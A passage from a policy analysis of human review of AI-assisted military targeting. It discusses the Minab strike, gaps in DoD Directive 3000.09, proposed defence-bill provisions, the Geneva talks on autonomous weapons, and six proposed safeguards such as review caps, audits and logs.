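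The law still requires the centre. The policy chief told the inspectors that the department was complying because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors disagreed because the law also sets nine purposes for the centre, and three of them depended on the database that the Army had stopped funding. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar complaint in a letter to Hegseth (The Intercept, 2026).

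A law that requires an office is fairly easy to evade, because keeping a few staff may be enough to claim compliance. Requiring a review of certain targets would be harder to evade. At Minab, planners could legitimately leave out the civilian-harm team.

Nobody knows whether the system saved any lives. In 2024 GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measure the plan's effects, but the Pentagon disagreed, so the system's defenders had no figures when critics attacked its budget.

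### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, designers must make sure that the people who command and operate such a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the setting.

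Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. The directive would apply to a missile that picked its own target, but not to Maven's recommendation of the same target, which an officer might approve within seconds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the gap on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact.

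Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend more on policy than on engineering. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous because their doctrine is to use them that way.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. The order also provides for yearly reviews and keeps commanders personally accountable (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revision.

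Accountability gives a commander a reason to be careful, but it doesn't provide a more recent photograph of the target or another half-hour to review the strike. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", but that would be true even if a person spent only 20 seconds on each one.

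### The defence bill

Congress could close part of the gap through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. Section 1524 of the House version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The directive should then cover Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

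The Senate version is more detailed. Section 1647 would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility", meaning they can supervise, interrupt or stop a system's use of force, ensure that it obeys the law, and understand the situation they are using it in. The Pentagon would have to train operators to question and override AI, and keep a register of AI failures.

Neither version limits the pace of operations. Just Security says the Senate proposals focus on the final decision to use force and largely neglect the earlier steps, in which staff develop and nominate targets. An officer with 72 seconds per target could lack the time to use any of the powers in the Senate definition. The register might also not have recorded Minab, since an old entry in a database that people maintain isn't clearly an AI failure.

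Two Senate bills come closer to protecting review itself. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and would write a civilian-harm office into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require uncertain or unusual AI outputs to go to a person for further review.

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and the Democrats who won both chambers in November would start again. Adam Smith is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee and wants to restore its oversight subcommittee, so officials may soon face more questions about targeting even if the bills fail.

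### The talks in Geneva

Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, as 163 states had urged in a UN committee a month earlier. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such negotiations, and the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

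Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these talks concern only autonomous weapons. They do not cover an attack in which a person approves the target, however little that person knows about it. A strict treaty could give armies a reason to keep a person approving targets, because doing so would exempt the system from the treaty.

### Six ways to protect review

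For now, the quality of review depends mainly on how commands staff and record their own work. This table shows six measures that might improve it, applied to a list of 1,000 fixed targets. The times and numbers are invented to give a sense of scale.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of 24 targets per reviewer in a 12-hour shift | Reviews that last seconds | 42 reviewers for one day |
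| A compulsory recheck of old records | Entries that are years out of date | 200 person-hours for 400 records |
| Review by someone with separate data | Errors common to everyone who uses one database | 100 person-hours for 300 sites near civilians |
| Logs of time spent and objections raised | Careless approvals that look the same as careful ones | Very little staff time |
| An audit of approved targets | Errors that every reviewer missed | 300 person-hours for 300 targets |
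| Published rejection rates | Outsiders can't tell whether review changes anything | A few hours a month |

A cap of 24 targets a shift would allow about half an hour for each. Federal rules already set a similar limit in American civilian laboratories, where nobody may examine more than 100 cell slides, such as cervical smears, in 24 hours. The rules also forbid laboratories to treat the maximum as a performance target. A military cap would need the same provision, or 24 a shift would soon become the quota.

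Planners could get round a cap on targets by grouping several buildings as one target. If the 12 structures on the Minab base and the school beside it counted as one target, the reviewer would have just over two minutes for each building. The cap should therefore count buildings. There is no direct evidence from targeting that a cap reduces errors.

Minab is the strongest evidence for rechecking old records, and it also shows that a senior officer's approval is not enough. A better rule would remove a target from the list once its record reached a certain age, and restore it only after an analyst had attached a recent image and a source from outside the database.

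Somebody in a hurry might update the date without looking at the building. Requiring staff to include the new image in the file would make this easier to catch. The checks could seriously hinder military operations at the start of a war, because 400 of the 1,000 targets would be unavailable until staff had rechecked them, and most would probably turn out to be valid.

Of the six measures, adding a reviewer with separate data has the best support, because the reviewers in both Belgrade and Minab relied on records that contained the same mistake as the targeting data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. That would take far more time and would add little protection if each stage used the same record.

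The reviewer also needs to know what the command is planning. Bryant, a source quoted by The Intercept, says the centre's remaining staff can't see operations and that most of their work is "being thrown into the wind". A command could undermine the review by making it optional and then cutting the team. It could also give the team a "separate" source that was only a copy of the main database, so the reviewer should have to record where each fact came from.

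Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A log of each review could show whether the person approving a target spent 20 seconds or 30 minutes on it, which sources they opened, and who answered any objection. It would also make inquiries like the one into the Kabul strike easier.

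The software should record these details automatically. The tracking tool for the civilian-harm plan was unreliable partly because people filled it in themselves. Even an automatic log can mislead, since an analyst can leave a file open while away from their desk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also suggest keeping the AI's written reasoning, although it may not accurately describe how the system reached its recommendation.

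An auditor rechecks approved targets with sources that the reviewers did not use. Suppose 8 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong. A random sample of 50 has a 34% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 has a 94% chance. A small audit that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the list is accurate. Staff could do the larger audit in peacetime, when a fixed target list already exists and nobody is waiting to attack.

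Auditors also have to check whether targets are correct, because checking whether staff followed procedures can't show this. In May 2021, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that Central Command had followed doctrine and its own procedures when it chose and struck targets, though its civilian-casualty records had gaps. The inspection covered earlier operations, and the Kabul strike came three months after the finding. Commands can also undermine an audit by choosing the sample themselves or denying access, as officials did with the tracking tool.

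A command could publish the share of proposed targets that its reviewers reject. If they rejected none of 5,000, outsiders would have reason to question the purpose of the review, although a low rate might also mean that analysts nominate targets carefully. The rate is also easy to inflate. A command that rejects 20 of 1,000 proposals could raise its rate from 2% to 18% by adding 200 hopeless proposals and rejecting them all. No experiment or inquiry described so far tests whether publication improves review. The rate would be more informative if the command also published the number of errors that auditors found among the approved targets.

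A command could avoid several of these measures by moving a strike into a category with fewer checks. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, writes that some American targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence. The logs should show how many strikes a command treated as planned, dynamic or self-defence, because a sudden shift between these categories would be worth investigating.

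A writer for Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a seventh measure, a "civilian stop rule". After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to explain the AI system's role in public and suspend its use in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined the data and the approval process. After Minab, the rule might have stopped Central Command from using Maven for planned strikes on old fixed sites while bombing continued. An enemy could fake evidence to trigger the rule, and commanders could define "comparable" so narrowly that nothing qualified.

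### What Congress could ask

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials tend to answer general questions on this subject by saying that humans make the decisions.

Lawmakers could also ask narrower questions about gaps in the public record on Minab. They could ask how many of the first 1,000 targets in Iran had records that needed rechecking, how many of those targets staff removed, and how long reviewers spent on the rest. They could also ask who now checks targets against information from outside the military's databases, and whether that person can delay a strike. A later audit could show whether any of the answers were false.

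### Secrecy, manpower and tempo

The military has a good reason to keep some review figures secret. If an enemy learned that reviewers rejected nearly every target near a clinic, it would have a strong incentive to put its launchers there. Congress's defence committees could receive the detailed figures in private, while the public saw only totals after a delay. The Pentagon is already willing to disclose its pace when that suits it. In the xAI court case, it gave a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Disclosing how many targets were rejected in those four days would probably not help Iran much more.

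Staffing is a constraint, since the civilian-harm programme struggled to find qualified people even when it had money, but review needs fairly few of them. Just Security cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars of 17,000 targets in the American and Israeli campaign in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. With the cap in the table, 18 reviewers on duty each day could examine that day's targets once, and 54 could examine them three times. Software could do some of the searching. According to Just Security, the Pentagon had no programme dedicated to AI for protecting civilians, although the changes to Maven after Minab are a partial step towards one.

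David Deptula, the retired general who criticised slow approvals in Afghanistan, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. The 2022 plan states that the system would also work in a large war, but nothing the Pentagon has published shows that anyone has tested this. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight such a war, evidently saw some use for the system, because it completed its own civilian-harm policy in May 2025, after other parts of the military had begun to abandon theirs.

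Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that misidentifying targets also wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal work, which would matter more in a long war against a strong enemy. This is a good argument for checking fixed sites before the fighting starts, but it does little to answer Deptula on launchers that move within minutes. Against those launchers, most of the six measures could apply only to the rules staff write beforehand and to audits of the strikes afterwards.
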